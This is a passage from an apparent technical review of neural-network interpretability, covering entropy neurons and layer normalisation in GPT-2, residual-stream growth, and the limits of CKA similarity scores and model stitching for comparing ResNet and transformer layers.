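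Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through normalisation by replacing the neuron's activation with its average value and recording the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), first with σ free to change and then with σ held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six of the suspected neurons, holding σ fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They call these entropy neurons, because they change the entropy of the prediction (how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words) and rarely change which word is most likely. They found similar neurons in models from several families with up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

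One of the six neurons seems to act as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. In passages that repeated earlier text, where the model usually predicts the next word with high confidence, preventing this neuron's activation from rising above its average reduced the output entropy by up to 70%.

The finding comes from comparing the effect with σ free and with σ fixed, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. It covers only the last layer, where a neuron's output goes directly to the final normalisation. In earlier layers, a change in σ also affects every later branch, so separating the effect through σ from the neuron's other effects would be much harder.

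### Growth of the residual stream

In most language models, each branch reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so the stream can grow without making the branches' inputs too large. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's norm (the length of the activation vector) increases by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, nearly fivefold in total. Many other models show similar growth, but in some the norm falls across part of the network. The first position in a text behaves differently from the rest.

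In De and Smith's calculation, the variance grows by a constant amount per block, so each new branch contributes a smaller share of it than the last. Growth by a constant percentage lets later layers keep the same relative influence. In GPT-2 XL, this percentage growth comes at least partly from the weights, since those in the attention layers grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs.

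One proposed explanation for the growth of the residual stream's norm is that layers have difficulty removing old features. To cancel a feature exactly, a layer must write its negative at the right size, but normalisation hides that size. Writing new features at a larger size is easier. This explanation is incomplete, because Janiak and colleagues observed heads removing most of an earlier head's output. A model can learn roughly how large the correction should be if σ, the factor that normalisation divides by, is similar from word to word. Growth also offers a simple reason why early contributions fade. After the stream's norm increases fivefold, a contribution that no layer has touched is one fifth as large as before in the normalised stream. A layer's raw activation norm is therefore a poor guide to its influence unless a researcher compares it with the stream's norm at the same depth.

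### Removing layer normalisation from trained models

If σ hardly varied, a constant could replace it and the normalisation could be folded into the adjacent weights. Heimersheim (2024) tried this with GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Replacing σ with its average in all layers at once damaged the model beyond repair, but replacing it one layer at a time, with a little further training after each step, worked. After training on about 500 million words and word fragments, the model had a loss of 3.000 on the type of text used for this training, compared with 2.966 for an ordinary model with the same extra training. On The Pile, another text collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimated that a 0.05 increase in loss is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

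Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, adding a training penalty that keeps σ similar across positions. On a filtered version of The Pile, the models without normalisation had losses 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model, and longer training did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, a handful of unusual sequences raised the average loss of the largest of these models to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although its median loss was nearly normal. Normalisation may therefore make little difference on most text but still protect a model from extreme errors on rare inputs.

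Researchers also used the modified models to test interpretability methods. In the original GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution differed from the true direct effect of attention heads by 49% of that effect's average size. Without normalisation the error was zero, as expected mathematically. Removing normalisation did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. Its errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer, although many researchers had blamed layer normalisation.

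The entropy neurons stopped working in the version of GPT-2 Medium without normalisation. Replacing any of the three strongest with its average value increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in this version. The version without normalisation was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. These results fit Stolfo and colleagues' account well, but some of the change came from the extra training, since the same neurons also had less effect in a model that received that training and kept its normalisation.

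Baroni and colleagues' experiments show that GPT-2 can be retrained to perform almost as well without layer normalisation. They conclude that layer normalisation can't play a substantial role in language modelling, which is a broader claim than the experiments support. The original models do use it, as the entropy neurons show, and the retrained ones had to reorganise to work without it. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm at the first position reaches about 3,600 in the original but stays between roughly 300 and 500 in the version without normalisation. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the old ones.

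## Similarity scores for block outputs and block interiors

Researchers often use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare what two layers represent. It gives each pair of layers a score between 0 and 1, whereas norms and learned scales measure only how much a branch adds to the residual stream. CKA provides some of the clearest evidence that block outputs can match while the branches differ.

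### How linear CKA works

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing the layers of neural networks. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the same images through both layers and write each image's activations as one long row, with a column for every neuron (one channel at one position). This gives a table X for one layer and a table Y for the other.
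2. Subtract the mean from each column.
3. Within each layer, take the dot product of every pair of rows. It is large and positive if the layer represents two images in a similar way, and negative if they lie on opposite sides of the average.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two layers' sets of dot products.

The same score also follows directly from the columns:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

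YᵀX contains, up to a constant factor, the covariance of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other. The notation ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when one layer's dot products are a fixed positive multiple of the other's, and 0 when no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.

The earlier example with wheels and dogs' faces shows which differences leave the score unchanged. Two inner channels detected one object each, and two output channels contained their sum and their difference. After centring, the dot products for the three images are:

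| Pair of images | Inner channels | Output channels |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel with itself | 5 | 10 |
| Dog's face with itself | 5 | 10 |
| Both objects with itself | 2 | 4 |
| Wheel and dog's face | −4 | −8 |
| Wheel and both objects | −1 | −2 |
| Dog's face and both objects | −1 | −2 |

Every number doubles, so CKA is exactly 1. Taking the sum and difference only rotates the activations (with a reflection) and scales them all up by the same factor, and neither change affects the score. This helps when comparing separately trained networks, whose channels come in different orders. But it also prevents CKA from distinguishing a layer with one channel per feature from a layer whose channels each respond to several features.

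Rescaling a single channel changes the CKA score. Inside a branch, the next convolution's weights can offset the scale of an inner channel, so two branches that compute the same function can have different CKA scores at their inner activations. The branch output doesn't have this problem, because the skip connection fixes the scale at which the two paths meet. A low score between branch outputs is therefore better evidence of a real difference than a low score between inner activations.

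Some similarity scores stay the same under any invertible linear map, including one that rescales channels separately. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score can't distinguish two layers if, in each layer, the activation vectors for different images are linearly independent. This is possible once a layer has as many neurons as there are images. A first-stage block output in ResNet-18 has about 200,000 neurons, so a useful comparison could require more than 200,000 images.

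They also tested whether CKA could match corresponding layers across networks. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network without skip connections on CIFAR-10, each from different starting weights, and looked for each layer's most similar layer in the other copies. With linear CKA, this was the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time. The rate was 45.4% with linear regression and at most 15.1% with any version of canonical correlation analysis, an older family of methods.

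The results were less clear for transformers, which were tested at several points in each residual block. Linear CKA identified the right block 86.0% of the time from the branch output and 73.6% of the time after the residual addition. A variant of CKA that gives more weight to small distances between images did better after the addition, at 98.1%, than from the branch output, at 89.1%. Which measurement point works better therefore depends on the version of CKA.

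### The grid pattern in ResNet-62

Kornblith and colleagues next calculated linear CKA between all pairs of layers in a ResNet-62 trained on CIFAR-10. The scores formed a grid pattern, which the researchers attributed to the architecture. Block outputs resembled other block outputs, especially within the same stage, while activations inside one block didn't resemble those inside other blocks. A ResNet-62 of the standard CIFAR design has 30 blocks with two convolutions each, so the activations inside a block are probably those after the first convolution, where rescaling can affect the score.

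In networks without skip connections, high similarity between layers had been a sign that the later layers were adding little. Accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 93.7% with 34 and 91.3% with 66. In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one, and probes stopped improving less than halfway through. High similarity between a ResNet's block outputs doesn't show that its later blocks add little, because a skip connection makes successive outputs similar even when each branch adds something new.

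The grid compares different blocks of one network, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to perform the same function. It does not test whether block outputs hide differences between networks, which would require comparing corresponding blocks of different networks at both measurement points.

### Matching block outputs with different branches

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues made this comparison in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021). They trained three ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with class labels and three with SimCLR, using three sets of starting weights for each method. SimCLR needs no labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar outputs, while keeping those outputs distinct from the outputs for other images.

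For each of the 16 blocks, Grigg and colleagues recorded both the branch output and the block output on the 10,000 test images.

| Networks compared | Branch outputs | Block outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different starting weights | mostly resemble only the same block's branch | resemble the same block's output and those of nearby blocks |
| Supervised and SimCLR, earliest blocks | similar | similar |
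| Supervised and SimCLR, middle blocks | much less similar | similar |
| Supervised and SimCLR, last stage | much less similar | diverge rapidly |

The top row is a baseline that compares two supervised networks differing only in their starting weights. Their corresponding branches still resembled each other, so random starting weights alone can't explain why the branches of a supervised and a SimCLR network differed more. Something about the training method must have contributed to the difference.

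The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through the data and the supervised networks for 300, and the two groups used different batch sizes and different random alterations to the images. Any of these differences, rather than the use of labels, could have influenced the branches.

Grigg and colleagues suggested that the earliest branches are similar because both methods need the same basic detectors, such as filters for oriented edges. They concluded that after these layers, the two methods reach similar representations by different means. They also noticed that SimCLR networks seemed to stall at the start of each stage, with block outputs resembling those of earlier supervised blocks, before catching up.

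Further tests explained the divergence in the last stage. Linear probes predicted the class steadily better with depth in both kinds of network, so neither was losing information about the classes. The researchers also gave each network two differently altered versions of the test images and used CKA to compare the activations. In SimCLR networks, the activations for the two versions became more alike with depth, particularly in the last few layers. In supervised networks, they became less alike until the last stage, where they became slightly more alike. CKA with the class labels rose throughout both kinds of network, but much faster in the last stage of the supervised ones. The final layers of each network therefore seem to serve that network's own training goal.

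These tests used only block outputs, so they don't show how the middle branches differ. A supervised branch and a SimCLR branch might detect different things, or the same things in different proportions.

This study is the most direct evidence that block outputs can conceal differences between branches, because it applies the same score to both points in the same networks. However, it covers only one dataset of small images and one architecture, and relies on a single score, which Grigg and colleagues present for the branches only as a colour map. They also did not intervene in the networks, for example by attaching part of one to part of another. The low scores show that the branches have different activations, but they don't establish that the branches have different functional roles.

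### How a shared skip signal raises the score

A calculation shows how block outputs can score as similar even when the branch outputs are uncorrelated. Suppose the skip connection carries the same signal S in two networks, and the branch adds P in one and Q in the other. P and Q are uncorrelated with S and with each other, and each has a covariance one tenth that of S. All columns have a mean of zero, and no ReLU follows the addition.

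1. The block outputs are S + P and S + Q.
2. Call SᵀS simply C. Then PᵀP and QᵀQ are both 0.1C, while SᵀP, SᵀQ and QᵀP are all zero.
3. For the top of the CKA formula, (S + Q)ᵀ(S + P) = SᵀS + SᵀP + QᵀS + QᵀP = C. Its squared size is ‖C‖².
4. For the bottom, (S + P)ᵀ(S + P) = C + 0.1C = 1.1C, and the other network gives the same result. The product of their sizes is 1.1‖C‖ × 1.1‖C‖ = 1.21‖C‖².
5. CKA between the block outputs is therefore 1/1.1² = 1/1.21, or about 0.83.
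6. CKA between the branches is 0, because QᵀP is zero.

These branches aren't negligible. A tenth of the variance means a standard deviation about 32% as large as that of the skip path. If the branches have r times the covariance of the skip path, the score for the block outputs is 1/(1 + r)²:

| Branch covariance relative to skip path | CKA between block outputs | CKA between branches |
|---|---|---|
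| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The same arithmetic produces a grid when the layers of a single network are compared with each other. The score between a block's input S and its output S + P is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, while the score between S and the branch output P is 0.

CKA between branches can also exaggerate a difference. Because the score doesn't depend on overall scale, two unrelated branches score 0 whether they contribute half of the block output's variance or a thousandth. To know how much the difference matters, a researcher also needs to know how much the branches contribute to the output.

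The calculation for one block doesn't fully explain Grigg and colleagues' result. The second and third stages of ResNet-50 contain ten blocks. If each block added an unrelated contribution with a tenth of S's covariance, the contributions after all ten would together have as much covariance as S, and CKA between the block outputs would have fallen to 1/2² = 0.25. (This ignores the projections at the start of each stage.) Yet the block outputs stayed similar until the last stage, so the middle branches must have been smaller than in this example, partly related, or different individually but similar in total.

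Two networks' branches can differ at each block and still add up to the same total. Suppose one network adds P in one block and Q in the next, while the other adds Q first and then P. The branches score 0 at both blocks. The block outputs score 0.83 after the first block and 1 after the second, where both equal S + P + Q. The stalling at the start of each stage fits this explanation, since it suggests that SimCLR networks perform some of the same computation in later blocks. A straight swap of two branches would produce high scores between blocks at different depths, which Grigg and colleagues don't report. Computation spread over several blocks might not produce such scores.

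### A theorem that seems to disagree

A recent mathematical result suggests that if block outputs match, the interiors should match too. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, consider two networks whose activations match in two adjacent layers, up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). They prove that if the task uses every neuron in the earlier layer, the individual neurons there must also match, apart from their order and scale.

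The proof relies on the bend that ReLU creates at zero. An affine map can't remove a bend, so if the neurons of two networks bend at different places, the next layers can't match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for small enough networks and hard enough tasks, a match at the last layer implies a match at every earlier layer. Other versions of the theorems allow for small mismatches.

The theorems assume networks with few dispensable neurons, which may not hold for Grigg and colleagues' networks. ResNet-50 is very large for sorting small images into ten classes, and Casper and colleagues found many dispensable units in wide ResNets. The theorems also don't cover neurons whose ReLU never changes its input, such as the channel ReLU(d + 10) in the earlier brightness example. If the conditions did hold, it would be hard to explain how the block outputs could match while the branches differ.

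A high CKA score also doesn't mean that two representations match up to an affine map. In the worked case, the score is 0.83 even though the two block outputs differ by everything their branches added. So the theorem gives a reason to expect more agreement between branches in small networks on hard tasks. Researchers could test this by repeating Grigg and colleagues' comparison with narrower ResNets or harder datasets.

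### Long runs of similar layers

Skip connections aren't the only reason for high scores. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) calculated CKA between all layers of ResNets of different depths and widths, including layers inside the blocks. Smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed the familiar grid. Larger ones also had long runs of layers with very similar scores, mostly in the last two stages. When the researchers reduced the training data, such runs appeared in smaller networks too.

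Nguyen and colleagues call these runs "block structure" because each one looks like a solid square on the map of scores. The name does not refer to residual blocks. A run can span many of them, and the same pattern appeared in wide networks retrained without skip connections.

They traced the runs to the first principal component, which is the single pattern of activation that accounts for the most variation between images. CKA gives patterns with more variance much more weight. Suppose a layer has one pattern with a variance of 100 and ten others with a variance of 1 each. Another layer shares the main pattern, but its ten smaller patterns are unrelated to those of the first layer. The score is

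100² / (100² + 10 × 1²) = 10,000 / 10,010 ≈ 0.999

The score is almost 1 even though ten of the eleven patterns differ completely. Without the shared pattern, it would be 0. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first principal component from the real networks' activations, the runs nearly disappeared.

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) then found that a small group of images was responsible for the main pattern. The pattern was weak for most images, but for a few it was orders of magnitude stronger than for the median image. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random initial weights and training order.

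To test whether the background was responsible, the researchers created single-colour images by copying the top-left pixel of a dominant image across the whole picture. These images produced larger activations than the originals. The network with blue dominant images responded strongly to solid blue but not to solid white, and the other network did the reverse. Training with random colour changes reduced the runs of similar layers.

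The runs disappeared from the maps of all three ResNet-164s when the researchers left out the 10% of test images with the strongest main pattern. In one network, leaving out 1% was enough. A CKA score for a whole test set can therefore depend mostly on a small fraction of its images, and be a poor measure of how similarly two layers represent the rest.

Layers within a run can still be computing even when their similarity scores are high. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues found that ReLU set a similar proportion of activations to zero inside and outside the runs. Each layer was therefore still applying a nonlinear step, although removing some of these blocks had little effect on accuracy. Probes before and after the residual additions also indicated that skip connections helped to preserve the representation along a run.

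Dominant images probably don't explain why block outputs matched in Grigg and colleagues' study, because these images vary between training runs and so tend to lower the scores between separately trained networks. They could have contributed to the low branch scores if a few images produced very large branch outputs in one network but not in the other. Recalculating the scores without the images that produce the largest activations would test this, but nobody seems to have done so for the branches.

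### Studies since 2024

Researchers still often compare only block outputs. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) compares networks trained on different tasks, and its similarity analysis of ResNet-18 uses activations recorded after the addition in the first block of each stage. Given Grigg and colleagues' results, networks could score as similar at these points even if their branches are quite different. The choice of blocks may reduce this problem, since three of the four are downsampling blocks, which Longon found mostly overwrite their input.

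The study states where it took the activations, which helps because its labels, such as "layer1.0.relu", are ambiguous on their own. PyTorch's basic block uses the same ReLU module twice, once inside the branch and once after the addition.

*Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) tracks CKA between successive layers during training, but for ResNets it compares whole residual blocks. It reports that differences accumulate gradually from block to block. In the worked case, a block's input and output score 0.91 even though the branch adds something entirely new, so a high score between neighbouring blocks is weak evidence that the later block adds little.

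The best recent comparison of interiors and sums comes from transformers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained language models in 26 configurations. They trained each configuration from different starting weights, 50 times for models with two, four or eight layers and five times for those with twelve. They then matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy of the model. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between the heads' attention scores, which determine how much each position in a text draws on every other position.

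In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the first and last layers were more consistent than those in the middle. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads, which would be expected if a shared skip signal hid differences between branches. However, Bali and colleagues used CKA for the stream and attention scores for the heads, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Attention scores also show only where a head reads from, so two heads with similar scores could write different things. In deeper layers, the less consistent heads tended to matter more to the model than other heads in the same layer, so they were not just noise.

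Bali and colleagues also warn that CKA can be misleading when researchers compare separately trained models. In a related result, *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) reports that streams with high CKA were not always interchangeable in a model with several parallel residual streams.

Other work measures what the branches add without comparing networks. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports the size of each transformer layer's update relative to the stream and, as Csordás and colleagues did, the update's cosine similarity with the stream. Updates were nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle layers and more aligned with it in later layers. The worked case depends on roughly these quantities, since an update at right angles to the stream and 32% as long corresponds to a branch with a tenth of the skip path's covariance. If researchers measured them in ResNets, alongside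 CKA for both branches and block outputs, they could estimate how much of the similarity between two block outputs comes from the skip path alone.

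## Why similar statistics do not establish similar function

Researchers usually compare layers because they want to know whether the layers do the same job, but most of the available measurements answer an easier question. Three claims are easily run together:

- Two layers have similar summary numbers, such as mean, variance or sparsity.
- They represent inputs similarly, so that images close together in one layer are close together in the other.
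- They have the same functional role, so that changing or removing either one has the same effect on the network.

Three channels and four images are enough to separate them.

| Image | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Blue car | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Red bird | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Blue bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every channel has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and is active for half the images. But A detects cars and B detects red things. Their activations are uncorrelated, so their linear CKA is 0. Channels A and C have identical activations, so their CKA is 1. If the next layer adds A to the "car" score with a weight of 1 and gives C a weight of 0, removing A lowers that score by 4 for both cars, while removing C changes nothing.

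CKA can't distinguish A from C because it uses only activations, and a channel's function also depends on the weights applied to it.

The second claim is ambiguous. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) considers two networks that rank the distances between inputs in the same order, so every input has the same nearest neighbours in both. If one network stretches large distances more than small ones, the pair can pass a test based on nearest neighbours and fail one based on CKA.

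### Changing CKA while keeping the network's answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far CKA can fall when the network has no reason to care. They took a layer's centred activations, made a copy, and in the copy moved some of the images a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

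ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √D

Here ρ is the share of images that stay where they were, m is the average activation vector of those images, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and D is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary.

Moving a single image's activation vector is enough to bring the score close to zero, even though the two sets of activations are identical for every other image. With 10,000 images, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 9,999. Because the activations are centred, m is the moved image's original vector divided by −9,999. If that vector had average length and D is 100, the limit of the score is √100/9,999, or about 0.001. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move, the network's outputs don't change.

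Davari and colleagues tested this on a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images, then moved all the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly fell to about 0, although the same classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the activations for a single image also reduced CKA drastically, but they had to move much further.

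They then retrained a similar network to keep the original outputs while making the CKA scores between its layers match a chosen pattern. The original network was 85.9% accurate. A version with high similarity between all layers reached 85.5%, and one with low similarity between all layers reached 85.4%. They also made the map of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. When they examined the version with high similarity everywhere, they found that retraining had moved the representations of a group of images from a single class away from the rest, although the training goals did not specify this method.

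The researchers also retrained wide ResNet-34s to match the CKA map of a standard-width ResNet-34. This removed the long runs of similar layers that Nguyen and colleagues had described in wide networks.

| Width of ResNet-34 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times standard | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| 4 times standard | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| 5 times standard | 93.7% | 93.2% |

These experiments are convincing evidence that what a network computes as a whole doesn't determine its CKA map. They are weaker evidence about single layers, because the retraining preserved the final outputs but allowed the computation to be distributed differently across layers. Some layers' functions may have changed along with their scores.

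Davari and colleagues observed something close to the opposite case, a high score between layers with different functions, though they did not engineer it. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with two others, one trained on random labels and one untrained. CKA between the early layers was fairly high in both comparisons, although the filters looked completely different and the features were not equally useful when tested with linear probes. This is probably because early layers, even random ones, preserve much of the original image, so images that look alike have similar representations.

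### Scores that depend on the sample and on noise

CKA can also mislead when nobody manipulates the network. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard score approaches 1 for unrelated random data when neurons far outnumber images. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with N images and P neurons, the score is roughly P/(P + N). The output of a first-stage block in ResNet-18 has about 200,000 neurons. With that many neurons and 10,000 images, two such random tables would score 200,000/210,000, or about 0.95.

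The inflation comes from the dot product of each image's activations with themselves, which is large in any layer. The inflation is smaller for real activations, because neighbouring positions in a channel are correlated and so count as fewer independent neurons. The usual correction leaves out each image's dot product with itself, and Nguyen and colleagues used a version of this correction. A study that reports high scores for large block outputs therefore needs to state which version of the score it calculated.

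Noise can have the opposite effect, making similar representations look different. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a representation with a copy that also contains strong noise irrelevant to the task. If the useful part has k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA can be at most about √(k/P). For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1, even though the copy contains everything in the original. So two branches could score as very different just because one writes a lot of output that later layers don't use.

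Small changes, on the other hand, barely lower CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that the drop in CKA depends on the square of the size of a change. In the earlier example comparing a block's input and output, a branch one tenth as long as the skip signal lowers the score only to about 0.99. Such a change could still alter the network's answer if the next layer has large weights in that direction.

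### Testing scores against behaviour

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tests whether similarity scores are sensitive to changes that affect behaviour and insensitive to those that don't. It compares CKA with projection-weighted CCA, which belongs to the older family of canonical correlation methods, and with orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after rotating one set of activations as close as possible to the other.

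They began with BERT, a transformer language model, and deleted the principal components of a layer's activations, starting with those that varied least. For each score, they recorded how much they had to delete before the change exceeded the normal difference between two copies of BERT trained from different starting weights. They also trained a probe to classify sentences as positive or negative, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

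| Score | Components deleted before the change stood out (last layer) | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not show an unusual change until the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This happened because CKA gives more weight to high-variance patterns. Projection-weighted CCA had the opposite weakness. It gave layer 7 of one copy of BERT a lower similarity score with layer 7 of another copy than with any other layer of the same copy.

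For a more systematic test, Ding and colleagues collected many representations that differed in features such as depth or starting weights, and used the one with the best accuracy on some task as a reference. They ranked the others by how far they were from the reference in similarity and in accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The benchmark contains 30,480 examples, and the table shows some of the results.

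| Model | What varied | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | starting weights and layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT | starting weights and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT | random seed of the final training stage | accuracy on sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
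| ResNet-14 | starting weights and layer | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14 | random seed | accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

CKA does well when the representations come from different depths. The last row tests more directly whether corresponding layers have the same function, because it compares the same layer across 100 ResNet-14s that differ only in their random seeds. In that comparison, neither score predicted which networks would handle blurred or noisy images similarly.

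That result is a slightly unfair test of the scores. Accuracy on corrupted images depends on the whole network, and one layer might have little effect on it. Ding and colleagues also suggest that accuracy varied too little in their hardest tests for the scores to detect. Probe accuracy, the measure of behaviour in the more successful rows, shows what a new classifier can extract from a layer, which may differ from what the network's later layers use. The ResNet activations were taken after each convolution, but the published averages combine all 14 layers, so they don't show whether the scores work better inside a block or at its end.

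### Compensating changes in linear networks

For a simple kind of network, there is a proof that function and representation can vary independently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The first layer turns the input x into hidden activations W₁x, and the second turns these into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

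(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

so the first layer can transform the hidden activations by Q and the second layer can undo the transformation. If Q is a rotation, CKA stays at 1, but most choices of Q change it. Take 100 uncorrelated hidden neurons of equal variance, multiply one of them by 10, and divide the weight that reads it by 10. The output is the same for every input, yet CKA between the old and new hidden layers is only 0.20.

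The independence runs the other way as well. If only W₂ changes, the network computes a different function from exactly the same hidden activations.

Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible. Most of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer. In one example, a plot of the hidden activations shows an elephant, though the network still performs its task perfectly. When they moved randomly through such solutions, a common similarity score between hidden layers fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function.

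Under either of two further conditions, the training data determine the similarity between every pair of inputs in the hidden layer, leaving only rotations and reflections free. The first condition is that the hidden activations and the weights applied to them are as small as possible. The second is that the weights into and out of the hidden layer are as small as possible. The two conditions produce different arrangements, so two networks with the same function can have a similarity score below 1 if each satisfies a different condition.

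Braun and colleagues proved that resistance to random noise in the weights selects solutions that tie the representation to the task. Resistance to noise in the inputs doesn't do this, and neither does good performance on new data. A preference for small weights during training could therefore explain why separately trained networks often look alike. That preference would come from the training method, so a researcher can't assume it in every network.

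The researchers also tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained to recognise handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. Some changes preserve a ReLU network's outputs exactly. An experimenter can reorder or rescale neurons, add neurons with zero outgoing weights, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. When the researchers added noise to the weights, networks altered by rescaling, adding neurons or duplicating them lost accuracy faster than the originals, much as the linear theory would suggest.

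Braun and colleagues did not test a residual network, but their argument should apply most directly to the inner channels of a branch, which only the next convolution reads. Block outputs are less free to vary because the skip connections tie them together. Blocks can still compensate for each other by addition. If one block adds something to the stream and the next removes it, the stream between them will differ from that of a network that never added it, even if the two networks' final outputs agree.

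It's less clear whether ordinary training pushes ResNets towards the solutions where representation follows function. Training usually penalises large weights, which should help. But batch normalisation cancels the scale of the preceding filter's weights, so penalising those weights doesn't directly keep the activations small.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network's later layers can use another network's activations. An experimenter freezes the layers of network A up to some point and the layers of network B after the corresponding point, then trains a small map, such as a 1×1 convolution, to connect them. If the combined network is about as accurate as B, then a simple map can convert A's activations into a form that B's later layers can use.

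Unlike CKA, stitching A's early layers to B's later layers takes those later layers into account. If Davari and colleagues' retraining moves a class's representations in a direction that has no effect on the next layer's output, stitching accuracy should not change. If a low-variance pattern is essential to B's outputs, its absence from A will reduce accuracy, even if the CKA score is high.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak did much to establish model stitching in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). They joined networks that had the same architecture but very different training, such as supervised and self-supervised, and accuracy hardly fell. Godfrey and colleagues' experiment was a stricter version of this test because the map between networks could only reorder and rescale channels.

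A stitched network can perform well even when the two original networks rely on different features. Suppose network A recognises cars by their wheels and network B recognises them by their shiny paint. Both cues appear together in ordinary photographs, so the map can send A's wheel signal to the place where B's later layers normally receive the paint signal, and the combined network will classify the photographs correctly. But it will fail on a car whose wheels are hidden, which B alone would recognise.

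Smith, Mannering and Marcu demonstrated the problem in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) by successfully stitching together networks with very different biases. They could even connect random noise to a trained image classifier, provided the noise formed clusters. In a classification task, the map only has to send each class to a region that the later layers assign to that class. A good result therefore shows that A's activations separate the classes in a usable way, but not that A and B detect the same things in an image.

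An experimenter could make the test more demanding by allowing only a very restricted map, comparing the full set of class scores instead of accuracy alone, and including images in which cues that usually appear together appear separately.

In a residual network, stitching at a block output transfers everything the earlier layers of A have computed, so it can succeed even if the corresponding branches of A and B differ, as they did in the supervised and SimCLR networks. To test a single branch, an experimenter could transplant it from A into B, with a small map before and after it. They would need to compare the resulting accuracy with B's accuracy when the branch is missing, because if B barely needs the branch, almost any replacement will preserve its accuracy.

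### Gradients and activation regions

Gradients are another way to include the later layers. In *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020) recorded a layer's activations for each image and the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. The gradient shows how the activations would have to change to reduce the network's error. They calculated the dot products between images separately for activations and gradients, multiplied the two sets entry by entry, and used CKA to compare the results. Two images then count as similar only if both their activations and their gradients are similar.

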